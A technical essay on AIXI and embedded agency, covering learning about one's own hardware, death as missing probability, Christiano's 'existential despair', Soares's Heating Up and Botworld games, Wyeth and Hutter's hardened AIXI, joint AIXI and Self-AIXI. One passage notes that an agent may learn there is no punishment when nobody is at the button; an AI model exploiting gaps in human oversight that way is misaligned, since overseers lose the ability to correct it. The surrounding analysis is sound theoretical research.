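Experience of partial damage would help AIXI a lot in learning about its body. Suppose the agent runs on twelve computers in different towns, which share their data. Whenever one burns down, the agent loses the camera and the arm in that town. After a few fires, the programs with the most weight will be those in which each town's percepts depend on the local computer. These programs also predict what happens when the last computer burns. An agent with only one computer has to generalise from less evidence, such as a cracked lens or a loose cable.

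For most of history, many people were dualists who believed that an immaterial soul steered the body, yet they still learned to keep away from falling rocks. This suggests that AIXI could also learn the consequences of what happens to its body. Human dualists also learned that wine would make them choose badly later in the evening, because people predict their own later choices from their earlier ones. AIXI makes no such predictions, so the human example doesn't suggest that it could learn what would impair its choices.

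If a scanner read the computer's memory and added the readings to AIXI's observations, AIXI could learn how heat or a knock changes the stored bits. But the readings are percepts, so they enter the calculation only where it averages over percepts. Even if AIXI could predict that the memory cell for its next action will contain L, it would still evaluate both L and R at that node and assume that it will take the better one.

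Designers can also build pain into the reward, by subtracting something whenever the robot gets close to damage. AIXI is very good at generalising, so after eight painful hazards it would probably expect the ninth to hurt as well. There are two difficulties:

- A small, brief punishment doesn't teach the agent that the damage itself would be permanent. Suppose approaching a cliff costs 1, and the agent gives a weight of 0.01 to programs in which 1,000 units of reward lie at the bottom. If it has nothing else to lose, it expects to gain 9 by jumping.
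- If humans deliver the punishment by pressing a button, the agent may work out that there is no punishment when nobody is at the button.

An automatic pain sensor avoids the second difficulty unless the agent can disconnect it. Either way, pain only changes the consequences AIXI predicts. Pain can make the robot protect its computer without the robot learning that the computer chooses its actions.

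### Death as missing probability

AIXI has another way to represent death, which needs no black image. Its mixture ξ is a semimeasure, so the probabilities of the next percept may sum to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over all percepts e.

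A policy gives an action only for the empty history at the start and for histories that end with a percept. If the environment never returns another percept, the agent never acts again, and it seems natural to call this death.

Martin and colleagues prove that dying in this sense has the same value as falling into a trap with a reward of 0 in every later cycle. The proof adds a percept, "dead", with a reward of 0. This percept gets all the missing probability, and once it occurs, it repeats for ever. The probabilities now sum to one, and every policy keeps its old value because each new term in the expected sum contains a reward of 0. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although the definition does not assign death a reward.

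This result applies to the recursive value. In the one-line equation with a fixed last cycle, death would also cancel earlier rewards.

AIXI's value formula implicitly assigns a reward of 0 to every cycle after percepts stop, so subtracting a constant from the rewards the agent receives can change which action it prefers. Suppose that ten cycles are left, action L gives a reward of 0.6 in every cycle, and action J makes the agent jump off a cliff, after which no percept arrives. L totals 6 and J totals 0, so the agent chooses L. Subtracting 1 from every reward it receives lowers L's total to −4 but leaves J's at 0, so the agent jumps.

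| Policy | Value with the original rewards | Value after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L in all ten cycles | 6 | −4 |
| J at once, then no percepts | 0 | 0 |
| J at once, if "dead" is an ordinary percept | 0 | −10 |

With the original rewards, the agent avoids the cliff. After the subtraction, each L gives a reward of −0.4 while silence is still worth 0, so the agent jumps. In the last row, the designer has made death an explicit percept, so the subtraction applies to death too. The agent then prefers L both before and after the subtraction, which would leave its preference unchanged in any environment whose probabilities sum to one.

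Martin and colleagues prove this reversal for AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, when an action leads to certain and immediate death. They tentatively suggest using the reversal as a safety device, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of making itself more powerful. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a risk. AIXI would also have to learn which actions are fatal, and its survival so far is misleading evidence about that.

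Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 in every cycle and otherwise always sends the same percept. A second, safe hypothesis is identical except that it never kills the agent. The risky hypothesis gives each percept a probability of 0.9, and the safe one gives it a probability of 1. If they start with equal weights, the safe hypothesis has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.9^10), or about 0.74, after ten cycles and 0.995 after fifty. The risk of death is still 0.1 per cycle, but only the agent's death could be evidence for it, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove in general that the weight of a risky true environment never rises relative to that of its safe counterpart.

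This applies only to risks that the agent has taken. If it always takes L and never jumps, both hypotheses about the cliff predict its percepts equally well, so it can go on believing that the jump would kill it. But a robot that has often bumped its computer without harm will become more and more confident that bumps are safe.

Missing probability therefore lets AIXI represent the end of its percepts, and even plan around it. It doesn't let AIXI represent a change in how its actions are chosen, because it describes percepts and actions ending together, whereas a damaged computer may keep acting by a different rule.

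### Two models that differ only about actions not taken

*AIXI and Existential Despair* (Christiano, 2011) argues that a physical approximation of AIXI may come to doubt that its actions have any effect, a worse problem than dropping an anvil on itself.

In his set-up, the agent runs on a computer inside an indestructible box. One wire carries percepts in and another carries actions out. The universe outside follows simple laws from a simple starting point, and the agent can work out what these are. To specify the signals on the two wires, given the universe, takes another 10,000 bits. Two models then suggest themselves:

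- **Model 1.** The agent's actions determine the signal on the output wire. Everything else follows physical law, and the percepts are the signals on the input wire.
- **Model 2.** Everything follows physical law, including the computer and the output wire. The percepts are again the signals on the input wire. The program receives the agent's actions but ignores them.

Both models predict every percept correctly. Model 2 simulates the computer that produces the agent's actions, so the right signals appear on the simulated output wire anyway. If the agent pulls L, the models compare as follows.

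| | After L, the action taken | After R, the action not taken |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | What L leads to | What R would lead to |
| Model 2 | What L leads to | What L leads to |

The models disagree only in the last column, which no percept can ever test. Experimenting doesn't help here, as it could for an agent that had never tried lever R. If the agent switches to R, the physical computer has switched to R too, so Model 2 is right again.

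Model 1 is longer than Model 2, though, because it has to specify where the agent's actions enter the physical world. Christiano estimates the difference at around 10,000 bits, which makes Model 2's weight greater by a factor of 2^10,000, or about 10^3010.

Model 2 gives every action the same value, so it doesn't affect the decision, and even a model with very little weight could determine it. Christiano thinks Model 1 is unlikely to do so, because many programs lie between the two in length. His example, Model 3, is Model 2 plus a large reward if the agent ever outputs a particular string of 19 bits. If this addition takes 100 bits, Model 3 still outweighs Model 1 by a factor of 2^9,900. So the agent outputs the string, gets no special reward, moves on to the next string, and so on. In practice many such programs would favour different actions at once, and the agent's behaviour would be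 more or less arbitrary.

One of several objections in the comments on Christiano's post is that the strange programs should cancel out, since for every program that adds a reward after some string, an equally short one subtracts it. But the cancellation would have to be extremely precise, because given the gap Christiano assumes, even a tiny imbalance among the shorter programs would matter more than Model 1.

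A better objection is to the gap itself. AIXI's environment programs receive the actions as free input, so a program that uses them doesn't have to describe the computer that produces them. Christiano's Model 2 needs no extra bits to describe the computer only because he assumes that the whole universe, including the computer, unfolds from a short description. If an agent modeled only its own surroundings, Model 2 would have to specify the contents of the computer's memory, which might take far more than 10,000 bits, while Model 1 could leave the computer out. Model 1 also has to locate the output wire, but this may take few extra bits once it has located the input wire next to it.

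Which model is shorter depends on what the agent is modelling, and I don't think the argument shows that despair is the normal outcome. It does show that good predictions are not enough, because two programs can give the same predictions for every percept the agent will ever receive and still lead to different actions.

Because AIXI is incomputable, no program in its hypothesis class calculates its action for every history, so the class contains no complete Model 2 of AIXI. But a program that matches AIXI's behaviour along the actual history would be enough, and that program may be short if AIXI has settled into a routine.

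Christiano also considers how a limited approximation of AIXI might avoid favouring Model 2. The agent can't run a full simulation of a world that contains its own computer, but it can easily compare its actions with the signals on the output wire. It can therefore check Model 1 in nearly every cycle but Model 2 in only a few. If it treats every unchecked signal as a possible error, Model 2 loses weight. Christiano doubts this argument, because a sensible agent should be able to believe in a simulation that it can't run, much as people believe that their brains obey physics. Observing its own hardware would push the agent further towards Model 2.

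That last point complicates the plan to teach AIXI about its body with mirrors and scanners. Model 2 accurately describes the process that chooses the agent's actions, a description critics say AIXI lacks. But the agent can't use this knowledge to choose an action, because expectimax evaluates actions by changing a model's input, and Model 2 ignores its input.

### The Heating Up game

In Hutter's framework, an environment can respond to the agent's actions but not to the computation that chose them. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives an example where this matters. An agent faces a box with ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but the agent must first reverse a hash, which takes vastly more computation than producing one. The box contains a thermometer, and if the agent's computer gets too hot, the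 box destroys the prizes.

| | Agent stays cool | Agent overheats |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| X | 10 | 0 |

Suppose two programs always choose P, one after ten steps of computation and the other after a trillion pointless steps. Hutter's environment receives the same action from both, so it must respond to both in the same way. Soares's box gives a prize to only one of them. Soares concludes that no combination of agent and environment in Hutter's framework can represent the game.

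Wyeth doesn't find the example convincing. He argues that if an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn whatever accompanies them, including heat. For example, each action could also set the computing budget for the next cycle. A large budget would then lead to a high temperature reading and an empty box, and an ordinary environment program could represent that connection. The agent might even learn to spread the hash computation over many cycles to stay cool and collect all ten prizes.

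If the approximation has no such control, Wyeth considers the game somewhat unfair, since no decision by the agent could have kept it cool. The agent could still learn to predict that it heats up in such situations. As he says, the details depend on where one draws the boundary around the agent. I think this mostly answers Soares on consequences, but the designer has to draw the boundary in the right place, and AIXI can't redraw it.

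In Wyeth's own, stronger version, the heat interferes with the agent's decisions, so the question becomes one about choice. He credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler case, in which a robot cleans up after a nuclear disaster and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer.

Suppose a job outside the contaminated room gives a reward of 0.6, while a job inside gives 1 if the robot presses the right button and 0 if it presses the wrong one. Radiation makes the robot press the wrong button half the time, so jobs inside give only 0.5 on average. If the history records the buttons the robot actually pressed, AIXI correctly learns that the right button gives 1 and the wrong one gives 0. When it plans another visit, it takes the maximum at the node inside the room, values the visit at 1, and goes back in. It will do so every time, and no percept will ever contradict its model.

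As in the lever game, the result is different if the history records the button that AIXI selected. Some environment program then represents the right button as faulty, so the room is worth 0.5 and the robot stays outside. One proposed repair therefore has the agent recompute its past actions.

### A robot that has to rewrite itself

Soares's other example, published in 2014, is a game in Botworld, a simulated grid world where each robot carries its own program in memory and other robots can read that program. He designed the game so that an agent can win only by changing its own code.

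The game has two cells and lasts five steps. The player's robot, Rob, starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The player's score is the total value of what robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega will swap its cargo for Rob's, but first it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory to check that Rob will go through with the deal. It drops its cargo only if those registers contain a simple, fixed program that will drop Rob's cargo and then wait.

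To win, Rob has to move right, put the required program into its registers, let it run, pick up the $100 and return home. A small hard-coded robot can do this. Suppose instead that Rob runs AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, and plays the game over and over. AIXItl sends commands to Rob's output register but can't write to the registers that hold its own program. Those registers contain AIXItl rather than the required program, so Omega never drops its cargo, however long AIXItl trains.

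But AIXItl may well learn to predict that Omega would pay a robot with the right registers, even though none of its actions can change them. Similarly, a person with tied hands may be unable to open a door but still understand how doors work. The game refutes a claim that AIXItl is at least as good as every other program within its limits *wherever someone installs it*, but it is weak evidence about what AIXItl can learn.

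One commenter proposed giving AIXItl the missing action through a wrapper program. The wrapper stores a backup of AIXItl, runs whatever program AIXItl has chosen as its action, and then restores the backup. Omega checks only the first eight registers, so the backup could be kept elsewhere in memory. For AIXItl, installing Omega's program is then an action like any other, and it can learn that this action earns $100.

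The wrapper works because the backup restores AIXItl afterwards. Without the backup, the first action could permanently replace AIXItl. Soares points out that the agent would no longer be AIXItl after the first step, so the theorems about AIXItl would not apply to it. The agent would also plan as if it would keep choosing the best action in every later cycle, although its replacement might not.

Even then, AIXI can represent something close to the truth. Its hypotheses include programs in which the world responds to AIXI's actions up to some cycle and afterwards to those of a successor, another program inside the environment. Under such a hypothesis, AIXI's actions after that cycle make no difference, so it has a reason to build a good successor before then. This is a larger version of the broken button in the lever game, because AIXI represents a change in how it chooses as a change in what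 its actions do.

AIXI's percepts do not directly support these programs before the first replacement, and after a botched replacement AIXI may no longer exist to learn from it. AIXI would have to learn about replacement by watching replacements in other machines, or from temporary replacements like those in the wrapper.

### Near-copies of AIXI

The successor programs have to be in AIXI's hypothesis class, so none of them can match AIXI for every possible history. Some can come close, for example by running AIXI's calculation with a limit on computing time. For any finite history, some program of this sort matches all of AIXI's actions so far. As the history grows, AIXI may have to replace that program with a more accurate and possibly longer one. Only a different hypothesis class could contain an exact copy of AIXI, and some variants of AIXI use such a class.

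Bounded approximations face a similar limit. Soares considers a predictor that only allows environment programs taking at most t steps per turn. The predictor has to run many such programs, so it takes more than t steps, and so does any world that contains it. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to the world it is in. Soares cites AIXItl as an example, though AIXItl limits the programs that compete to choose its actions, not the environment programs. The limit applies only to exact simulations, and people, who can't simulate their own brains either, get by with rough models.

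A near-copy could even be the robot's own computer. Suppose AIXI notices a machine in the laboratory whose outputs always match its own actions. It might hypothesize that the machine controls the robot's arm, and test this by changing one of the machine's unimportant outputs. If the arm follows the changed output instead of the action AIXI selected, AIXI has learned that its actions reach the world only through that machine. It then has the same reason to protect the machine as it has to protect the arm. This again requires the history to record the action AIXI selected. AIXI still regards the machine as a relay for its decisions, not as the place where it makes them.

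Other near-copies may be separate agents. Suppose AIXI and a near-copy, B, choose C or D at the same moment. Each gets 0.6 if both choose C and 0.2 if both choose D. If they differ, the one that chose D gets 1 and the other gets 0. In every round so far, B has made the same choice as AIXI. Two kinds of program fit this record:

- B runs its own calculation, and will choose C in the next round whatever AIXI does.
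- B's choice is always equal to AIXI's action.

The second program is short because it receives AIXI's action as input and only has to copy it. It is also allowed, since AIXI learns B's choice only after acting. If the second program has weight u and the other has weight 1 − u, C is worth 0.6 and D is worth 0.2u + (1 − u) = 1 − 0.8u, so AIXI prefers C if u is greater than ½.

Nothing physically carries AIXI's action to B, but AIXI may not discover this by switching to D for one round to test the copying program. If B is a good enough approximation of AIXI with a matching history, it will switch to D in the same round, and the copying program will predict correctly. Only rounds in which B's action differs from AIXI's can count against that program. If this happens once in a hundred rounds, AIXI will move to a program in which B copies it 99 per cent of the time, which makes C worth 0.594 and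 D worth 0.208. AIXI would then cooperate because it expects B to follow its action, though that hypothesis does not represent B as reasoning the way AIXI does.

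## Recomputing past actions to detect interference

In the lever game and in the irradiated room, AIXI could learn about a fault only if its history contained the action it had selected, not the one its hardware carried out. An *action corruption* occurs when these two actions differ. AIXI's definition assumes that this never happens, so it doesn't specify how AIXI should behave afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter were therefore able to choose that behavior, and they used this to construct a version of AIXI that can notice interference.

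### Histories that AIXI cannot produce

AIXI is the policy with the highest value, measured from the start. An off-policy history has probability zero under that policy, so the action AIXI would take there does not affect that value. In the lever game, for example, AIXI pulls R, so a bad plan for what to do after a first pull of L does not lower its value. In a footnote to the expectimax rule, Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that a policy may ignore the rule off-policy and still be optimal.

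Similarly, when Hutter states in his 2003 paper that the best policy is still the best in later cycles, he compares it only with policies that fit the same history.

The usual way to fill the gap is to apply expectimax to every history, whoever chose the actions in it:

π(h) = argmax_a V(h, a), for every history h.

After a recorded pull of L, the agent pulls L again because L has the higher value in the last cycle. It behaves like someone who takes over the controller after watching a stranger play a video game badly. The stranger's mistakes are evidence of what the buttons do, but not of how the new player will play.

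How one fills the gap makes no difference in ordinary environments. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, call two agents traditionally equivalent if they act alike on every history they can produce. Such agents collect the same rewards in any environment that responds only to actions. They can collect different rewards in an *extended environment*, which can also simulate the agent. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 at the start if the agent would take action a after a history in which it had taken action b. An agent that always takes a gets 1. A second agent that acts differently only after that history, which neither agent can produce, gets 0.

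Off-policy behaviour therefore matters if the world has access to the agent's program, or if something changes the agent's actions before they reach the world. Wyeth's construction is for the second case.

### Two places to put the fault

Let a_t be the action that the agent selects and a′_t the action that its hardware carries out. Let h′ be the history with the actions carried out. The *corruption function* f gives the probability of each a′_t, given the selection and what has happened so far:

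f(a′_t | h′, a_t).

One can attach f to the agent, which gives the *corrupted policy* f∘π:

(f∘π)(a′_t | h′) = Σ f(a′_t | h′, a_t) · π(a_t | h′), summed over all selections a_t.

The chance that the hardware carries out a′_t is the sum, over every action π might select, of the chance that π selects that action and the fault turns it into a′_t.

One can also attach f to the environment μ, which gives the *extended environment* μ_f (a different use of the term from that of Alexander and colleagues, since μ_f does not simulate the agent):

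μ_f(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t) = Σ μ(e_1 … e_t ‖ a′_1 … a′_t) · Π f(a′_i | h′_i, a_i).

The sum runs over every series of actions a′_1 … a′_t that the fault could produce, the product runs over cycles 1 to t, and h′_i is the history before cycle i. μ_f takes the agent's selections as inputs. The fault changes some of them inside μ_f, and μ responds to the resulting actions.

We can treat f as a fault in the agent, whose policy becomes f∘π, or as a fault in the environment, which becomes μ_f and sometimes fails to carry out the action the agent chose. Both describe the same system, but AIXI can have beliefs only about μ_f. If programs can compute μ and f, then μ_f is in AIXI's hypothesis class.

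### The hot room

Each day a robot can take a detour, which gives a reward of 0.7, or enter a hot room with two buttons. The correct button gives a reward of 1 and the wrong button gives 0. The heat flips the robot's choice 40 per cent of the time, so f assigns probability 0.6 to the selected button and 0.4 to the other. Suppose the robot has entered the room on each of the first hundred days and selected the correct button every time.

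| | History records the button pressed | History records the button selected |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | About 60 right, 40 wrong | 100 right |
| Payments | 1 after every right, 0 after every wrong | About 60 ones and 40 zeros, all after right |
| Learned value of the right button | 1 | 0.6 |
| Decision on the next day | Enter | Take the detour |
| Average payment from then on | 0.6 | 0.7 |

In the left-hand column, AIXI makes the same planning mistake as in the irradiated room and values the hot room at 1.

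More experience makes this worse. A program in which the buttons fail 40 per cent of the time gives each of the hundred payments in the left-hand column a probability of 0.6, while a program with sound buttons gives each a probability of 1. The hundred payments together reduce the weight of the first program relative to the second by a factor of 0.6^100, or about 10^(−22). In the right-hand column, a single 0 after "right" eliminates the program in which that selection always pays.

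The gap widens if the heat flips nine choices in ten. An agent whose history contains its selections learns to select the wrong button, which gives an average reward of 0.9, more than the detour gives, whereas an agent whose history contains the buttons pressed keeps selecting the right one and averages 0.1.

### Working out what the agent selected

A designer might simply log every selection. But interference inside the computer can change a selection before anything logs it, and then the log contains the wrong action. Wyeth and Hutter's version doesn't need a log, because it works out its past selections from the percepts. Fix a rule for breaking ties, so that π gives exactly one action for every history. Then calculate

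a*_1 = π(empty history),

a*_2 = π(a*_1 e_1),

a*_3 = π(a*_1 e_1 a*_2 e_2),

and so on up to the present. The new policy acts on this reconstructed history:

π_off(h′) = π(a*_1 e_1 … a*_(t−1) e_(t−1)).

The recorded actions in h′ don't appear on the right-hand side, so π_off ignores them.

Suppose that the robot's first three visits to the room pay 1, 0 and 1, because it pressed the right button, the wrong one and then the right one. To reconstruct its selections, it starts with the empty history and calculates that it would have selected the right button. It adds the payment of 1 and gets the same answer for the second visit, then adds the payment of 0 and gets the same answer for the third. The reconstructed history is right (1), right (0), right (1), so the robot has evidence that selecting the right button can fail. The reconstructed selections match the real ones because the robot made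 those by the same calculation from the same percepts. The tie-breaking rule matters because, if the robot had tossed a coin between two equally good actions, it couldn't recover the result from its percepts.

The idea already appears in Hutter's 2003 paper. He gives one form of the policy that uses the recorded actions and another that uses only percepts, after removing the past actions by "recursive substitution". He proves that the two forms choose the same actions, which is true as long as every selected action reaches the environment. If a fault occurs between selection and the environment, the two forms are different agents, and π_off is the percept-only form.

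A robot with a camera can still see what its hand did, even if it ignores the recorded actions. The picture of a hand on the wrong button is a percept, so it stays in the reconstructed history, next to the selection "right". Human memory may work in much the same way. People remember seeing and feeling their hands move, and they may reconstruct the decision afterwards. Wyeth finds this plausible but concedes that the argument is far from rigorous.

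Recomputing past actions also makes the calculation in cycle t roughly t times as long, because the agent has to repeat t − 1 earlier decisions. An agent that only has to be nearly optimal is still limit-computable, because the guess for the first action eventually stops changing, then the guess for the second, and so on.

Alexander and colleagues have a related construction, the *reality check*. Their agent also compares the actions in its history with those it would have taken, but if it finds a mismatch, it repeats its first action forever. They designed it for environments that simulate the agent. In one, the agent earns 1 if it acts as it would have acted had all its past rewards been 0, and −1 otherwise. An agent that learns from rewards would soon have acted differently without them, so the simulated copy finds a mismatch and repeats its first action. From then on, the environment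 rewards that action and punishes all others, a pattern that an ordinary learner can easily learn.

The real agent never freezes in their setting because the environment always receives the action the agent selected. In the hot room, it would freeze after the first slip, whereas π_off would learn from the slip.

### The equivalence theorem

The central result about π_off is that moving the fault from the agent to the environment changes nothing. For every series of percepts, the corrupted π_off in μ produces it with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI in μ_f. The proof is short:

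1. Take one series of actions carried out, a′_1 … a′_t. The probability that f∘π_off and μ produce it together with the percepts e_1 … e_t is μ(e_1 … e_t ‖ a′_1 … a′_t), multiplied by the probability that f∘π_off gives to each a′_i.
2. The probability of a′_i is a sum over everything π_off might select. But π_off ignores the actions carried out and is certain to select a*_i, so only one term of the sum is left, f(a′_i | h′_i, a*_i).
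3. The same percepts can arise from different series of actions carried out. Adding up the probabilities over all of these series gives exactly the formula for μ_f(e_1 … e_t ‖ a*_1 … a*_t).
4. An uncorrupted AIXI in μ_f selects a*_1 … a*_t if it receives these percepts, so it produces them with the same probability.

If two visits to the hot room pay 1 and then 0, the robot must have pressed right and then wrong. If it selected right both times, the probability of this is 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24. In μ_f, selecting right pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, so the probability of these two rewards is also 0.24.

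The usual extension fails at step 2 because its selection depends on the recorded actions. The same percepts can therefore lead to different selections, so step 3 no longer adds up to μ_f for a single series of inputs.

Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two agents also have the same expected reward. Wyeth concludes that π_off deals optimally with any computable fault, but this is true only in the sense that AIXI itself is optimal. The proof does not use the mixture ξ, and it works for any deterministic policy, including one that enters the hot room every day regardless of the payments. The theorem guarantees that π_off does as well as AIXI would if the fault were in the buttons. AIXI's performance in that case depends on its prior, and a dogmatic prior could still keep the robot in the room.

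The theorem also relies on the percepts being intact. If radiation flips bits in the robot's memory of its percepts, the robot reconstructs selections it never made. Because f takes only actions and percepts as inputs, it can represent heat from a long calculation only to the extent that the history determines how long the calculation was.

### What the robot learns about its hardware

Engineers could use π_off to teach a robot to protect its computer. In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, a character proposes making many barely safe modifications to AIXI's hardware, such as placing a magnet on a fuse to slow the right arm. Ordinary AIXI can learn from a slow arm, because the slowness affects what its actions do. If the magnet changes which action the computer sends, ordinary AIXI learns nothing about it from a history of the actions sent. π_off can detect a mismatch between the action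 it selected and the action sent, and a program that simulates the magnet and the circuit may be the shortest explanation. The same program could predict that an anvil would make every later selection fail. Fox's page on the *Anvil Problem* now mentions the argument that redefining off-policy behaviour may solve the problem in practice.

The robot might also learn so much physics that it favours a simulation of the whole computer that ignores the robot's selections, as Christiano feared. Wyeth's informal reply is that the selections are hard to predict from physics, while a program that takes them as input doesn't have to predict them. That program therefore predicts better when the hardware works properly, and the robot believes that its choices matter, but the physical simulation predicts better when the hardware fails.

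The reply depends on how large the advantage is. If the simulation gives each visible action a probability of 0.99, it loses about 0.0145 bits per cycle to a program that reads the selection. At that rate, the program needs about 690,000 cycles to make up Christiano's gap of 10,000 bits.

Even when π_off learns everything it can, it has no model of how it selects an action. It knows that selecting the right button in a hot room works 60 per cent of the time, which is enough for it to avoid the room. But it still assumes that it will select the best action at every later node, so it takes a maximum there. In the prize game with the moving horizon, the environment received every "wait" that the agent selected, so π_off would find no interference and would also wait forever.

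### Approximations and more computing power

Real machines can only approximate AIXI, so they don't always select the best action, and recomputing their past actions can mislead them after an upgrade. Suppose a robot's old computer makes so many errors that it selects the wrong button 40 per cent of the time, in a room that isn't hot. A faster computer replaces it and recomputes the old selections correctly. The robot then concludes that it selected the right button every time but got a reward of 0 in 40 per cent of cases. It may now take the detour for a reward of 0.7, although it would get 1 in the room, unless it suspects that the failures ended with the upgrade.

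Wyeth considers a more favourable possibility, in which the robot sees its old errors as corrupted actions and concludes that more computing power prevents corruption. He hasn't been able to prove that this happens, because the approximations may not converge in a stable way. He also grants that an agent may find it harder to predict the effects of gaining intelligence than of losing it. By 2025 he no longer thought that the theory of AIXI could address limited computing power directly, since an agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or scratch paper.

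Wyeth names two further limits of π_off, but is unsure whether either would matter in practice. π_off learns that it is part of the world only from interference that affects its performance, and perhaps can't learn this just from seeing that computers exist. It also can't reason from its own existence, for instance by favouring a theory of the world because more agents like itself would exist if the theory were true.

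There has been little later work on π_off. Wyeth named it "hardened AIXI" in July 2025, after the radiation hardening of electronics, and compared it with an agent that predicts its own actions. If a fault always swaps two actions, hardened AIXI learns to select the opposite of the intended action, as in the room that flips nine choices in ten. The other agent selects the intended action, so the fault makes it carry out the wrong one. Wyeth has continued to write about AIXI, but the hardened version does not appear in any title he published between mid-February and mid-August 2026.

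## Variants that predict their own actions

Hardened AIXI reconstructs its past selections but assigns no probabilities to its future ones. Several other variants of AIXI do predict their own future actions. The simplest predicts the whole history as one sequence, without distinguishing actions from percepts.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter call this variant *joint AIXI*. Wyeth recalls that when he first worked with Hutter, he convinced himself that this idea was a brilliant solution to AIXI's problem. Other researchers usually assumed it would fail, but nobody had proved that it would.

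Each of joint AIXI's hypotheses ν_i gives a probability to complete histories, actions included. The mixture is

ξ_U(h) = Σ_i w_i · ν_i(h).

From this mixture, joint AIXI takes only the probability of the next percept, given the history and the action, and then runs the usual expectimax. That probability is a weighted average of the predictions ν_i(e | h, a), with the weights

w_i(h, a) = w_i · ν_i(h a) / ξ_U(h a).

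The number ν_i(h a) is a product of one factor for each past percept and one for each action, including the action a the agent is considering. AIXI's posterior weights include factors only for the percepts. A hypothesis that assigned high probability to the agent's actions therefore gains weight in joint AIXI, and its predictions about percepts count for more.

Suppose a factory connects robots to lever machines. Lever L always pays 0.6, one cycle is left, and the robot has two hypotheses, each with a prior weight of ½:

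- R pays 1, and the factory has built a robot that pulls R with probability 0.9.
- R pays 0, and the factory has built a robot that pulls R with probability 0.1.

AIXI values R at 0.5, so it pulls L. When joint AIXI considers R, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Joint AIXI therefore values R at 0.9 and pulls it.

Joint AIXI's calculation selects R on both kinds of machine, so pulling R doesn't indicate which kind it is, and the average reward for R is only 0.5. Pulling R would be evidence of the better kind if the factory's settings really decided what the robot does.

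This is a standard dispute in decision theory. *Causal* decision theory evaluates an action by what it brings about, while *evidential* decision theory also counts what the action is evidence of. A 2015 paper by Everitt, Leike and Hutter extends both theories to agents that act repeatedly. An evidential planner can update on each action when the plan reaches it, as joint AIXI does, or update in advance on all the actions it plans to take. If the factory's robot plans to pull R twice, joint AIXI predicts the first payment with a weight of 0.9 on the good machine, although updating on both pulls would raise this weight to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. Wyeth and Hutter call the rule somewhat short-sighted for this reason.

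The agent's actions are evidence about its environment only if its beliefs connect its policy with its environment. If the prior weight of each policy-environment pair is a weight for the policy times a weight for the environment, the factors for the actions cancel, and the agent's percept predictions match those of AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor.

Such connections can be useful. In the game against the near-copy B, AIXI needed a hypothesis in which B's choice responds to AIXI's, but Joint AIXI only needs one in which the same rule produces both choices. Given that it chooses C, it then expects B to choose C too, for a reward of 0.6. Given that it chooses D, it expects B to choose D, for a reward of 0.2. Wyeth expects this kind of evidence to matter in games against copies, though he hasn't studied it.

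Joint AIXI assigns probabilities to its own next action, but it uses them only to weight its hypotheses. At later nodes it still takes a maximum over actions, so it would walk back into the irradiated room just as AIXI would, no matter how often it had pressed the wrong button there.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also starts from joint beliefs. The agent's hypotheses are "universes" that generate both its actions and its percepts. A single posterior over universes gives the agent a self-model, which predicts the next action from the history, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept from the history and the action. Because each universe contains the agent, other agents in the same universe can also have beliefs about it.

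### What joint AIXI can learn

Predicting actions makes learning harder. An agent like AIXI chooses its actions by an incomputable rule, so there may be no hypothesis that fits the whole history, even if a very simple one fits the percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI can predict rewards poorly even in a very simple environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it chose. One of AIXI's environment programs copies the action to the reward, so the mixture ξ always gives the correct series of rewards a probability of at least w, that program's weight. For joint AIXI, however, there is a series of actions for which the correct reward keeps getting a probability clearly below 1, even though predicting it only requires repeating the last symbol. The probability of the whole series of rewards then tends to 0. For example, if the correct reward got a probability of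 0.9 fifty times, those predictions alone would reduce the product to about 0.005.

The proof relies on a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. The series of actions can't be computable, because otherwise one program could generate the entire history and joint AIXI would learn it.

Joint AIXI's percept predictions therefore don't *dominate* AIXI's. One mixture dominates another if, for some positive constant c, it always gives the percepts at least c times the probability that the other does. In the copying environment, AIXI's probability stays above w while joint AIXI's goes to 0, so no such constant exists. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either. They also describe a compromise mixture that dominates both. It uses the percept predictions of every joint hypothesis but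 updates the weights on percepts alone.

The joint mixture can be normalised so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols sum to one. Surprisingly, this makes its probability for the correct percept tend to 1 in any deterministic environment of AIXI's class that never stops sending percepts, whatever the actions are. Whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance is an open question, but Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely.

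The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. A working joint AIXI would pick its own, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce one of the harmful series of actions. The theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not show that joint AIXI behaves badly.

### Self-AIXI

Joint AIXI predicts its actions but plans as though it could choose all of them. *Self-AIXI* uses its predictions in planning. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define it with two separate mixtures, the usual ξ over environments and a second one, ζ, over policies:

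ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · π(a | h).

Here ω(π | h) is the posterior weight of the policy π. Each action updates the weights of the policies and each percept updates the weights of the environments, by the same Bayesian rule. The agent then evaluates histories as if ζ were going to choose its later actions:

V_ζ(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · [r + V_ζ(hae)],

V_ζ(h) = Σ_a ζ(a | h) · V_ζ(h, a).

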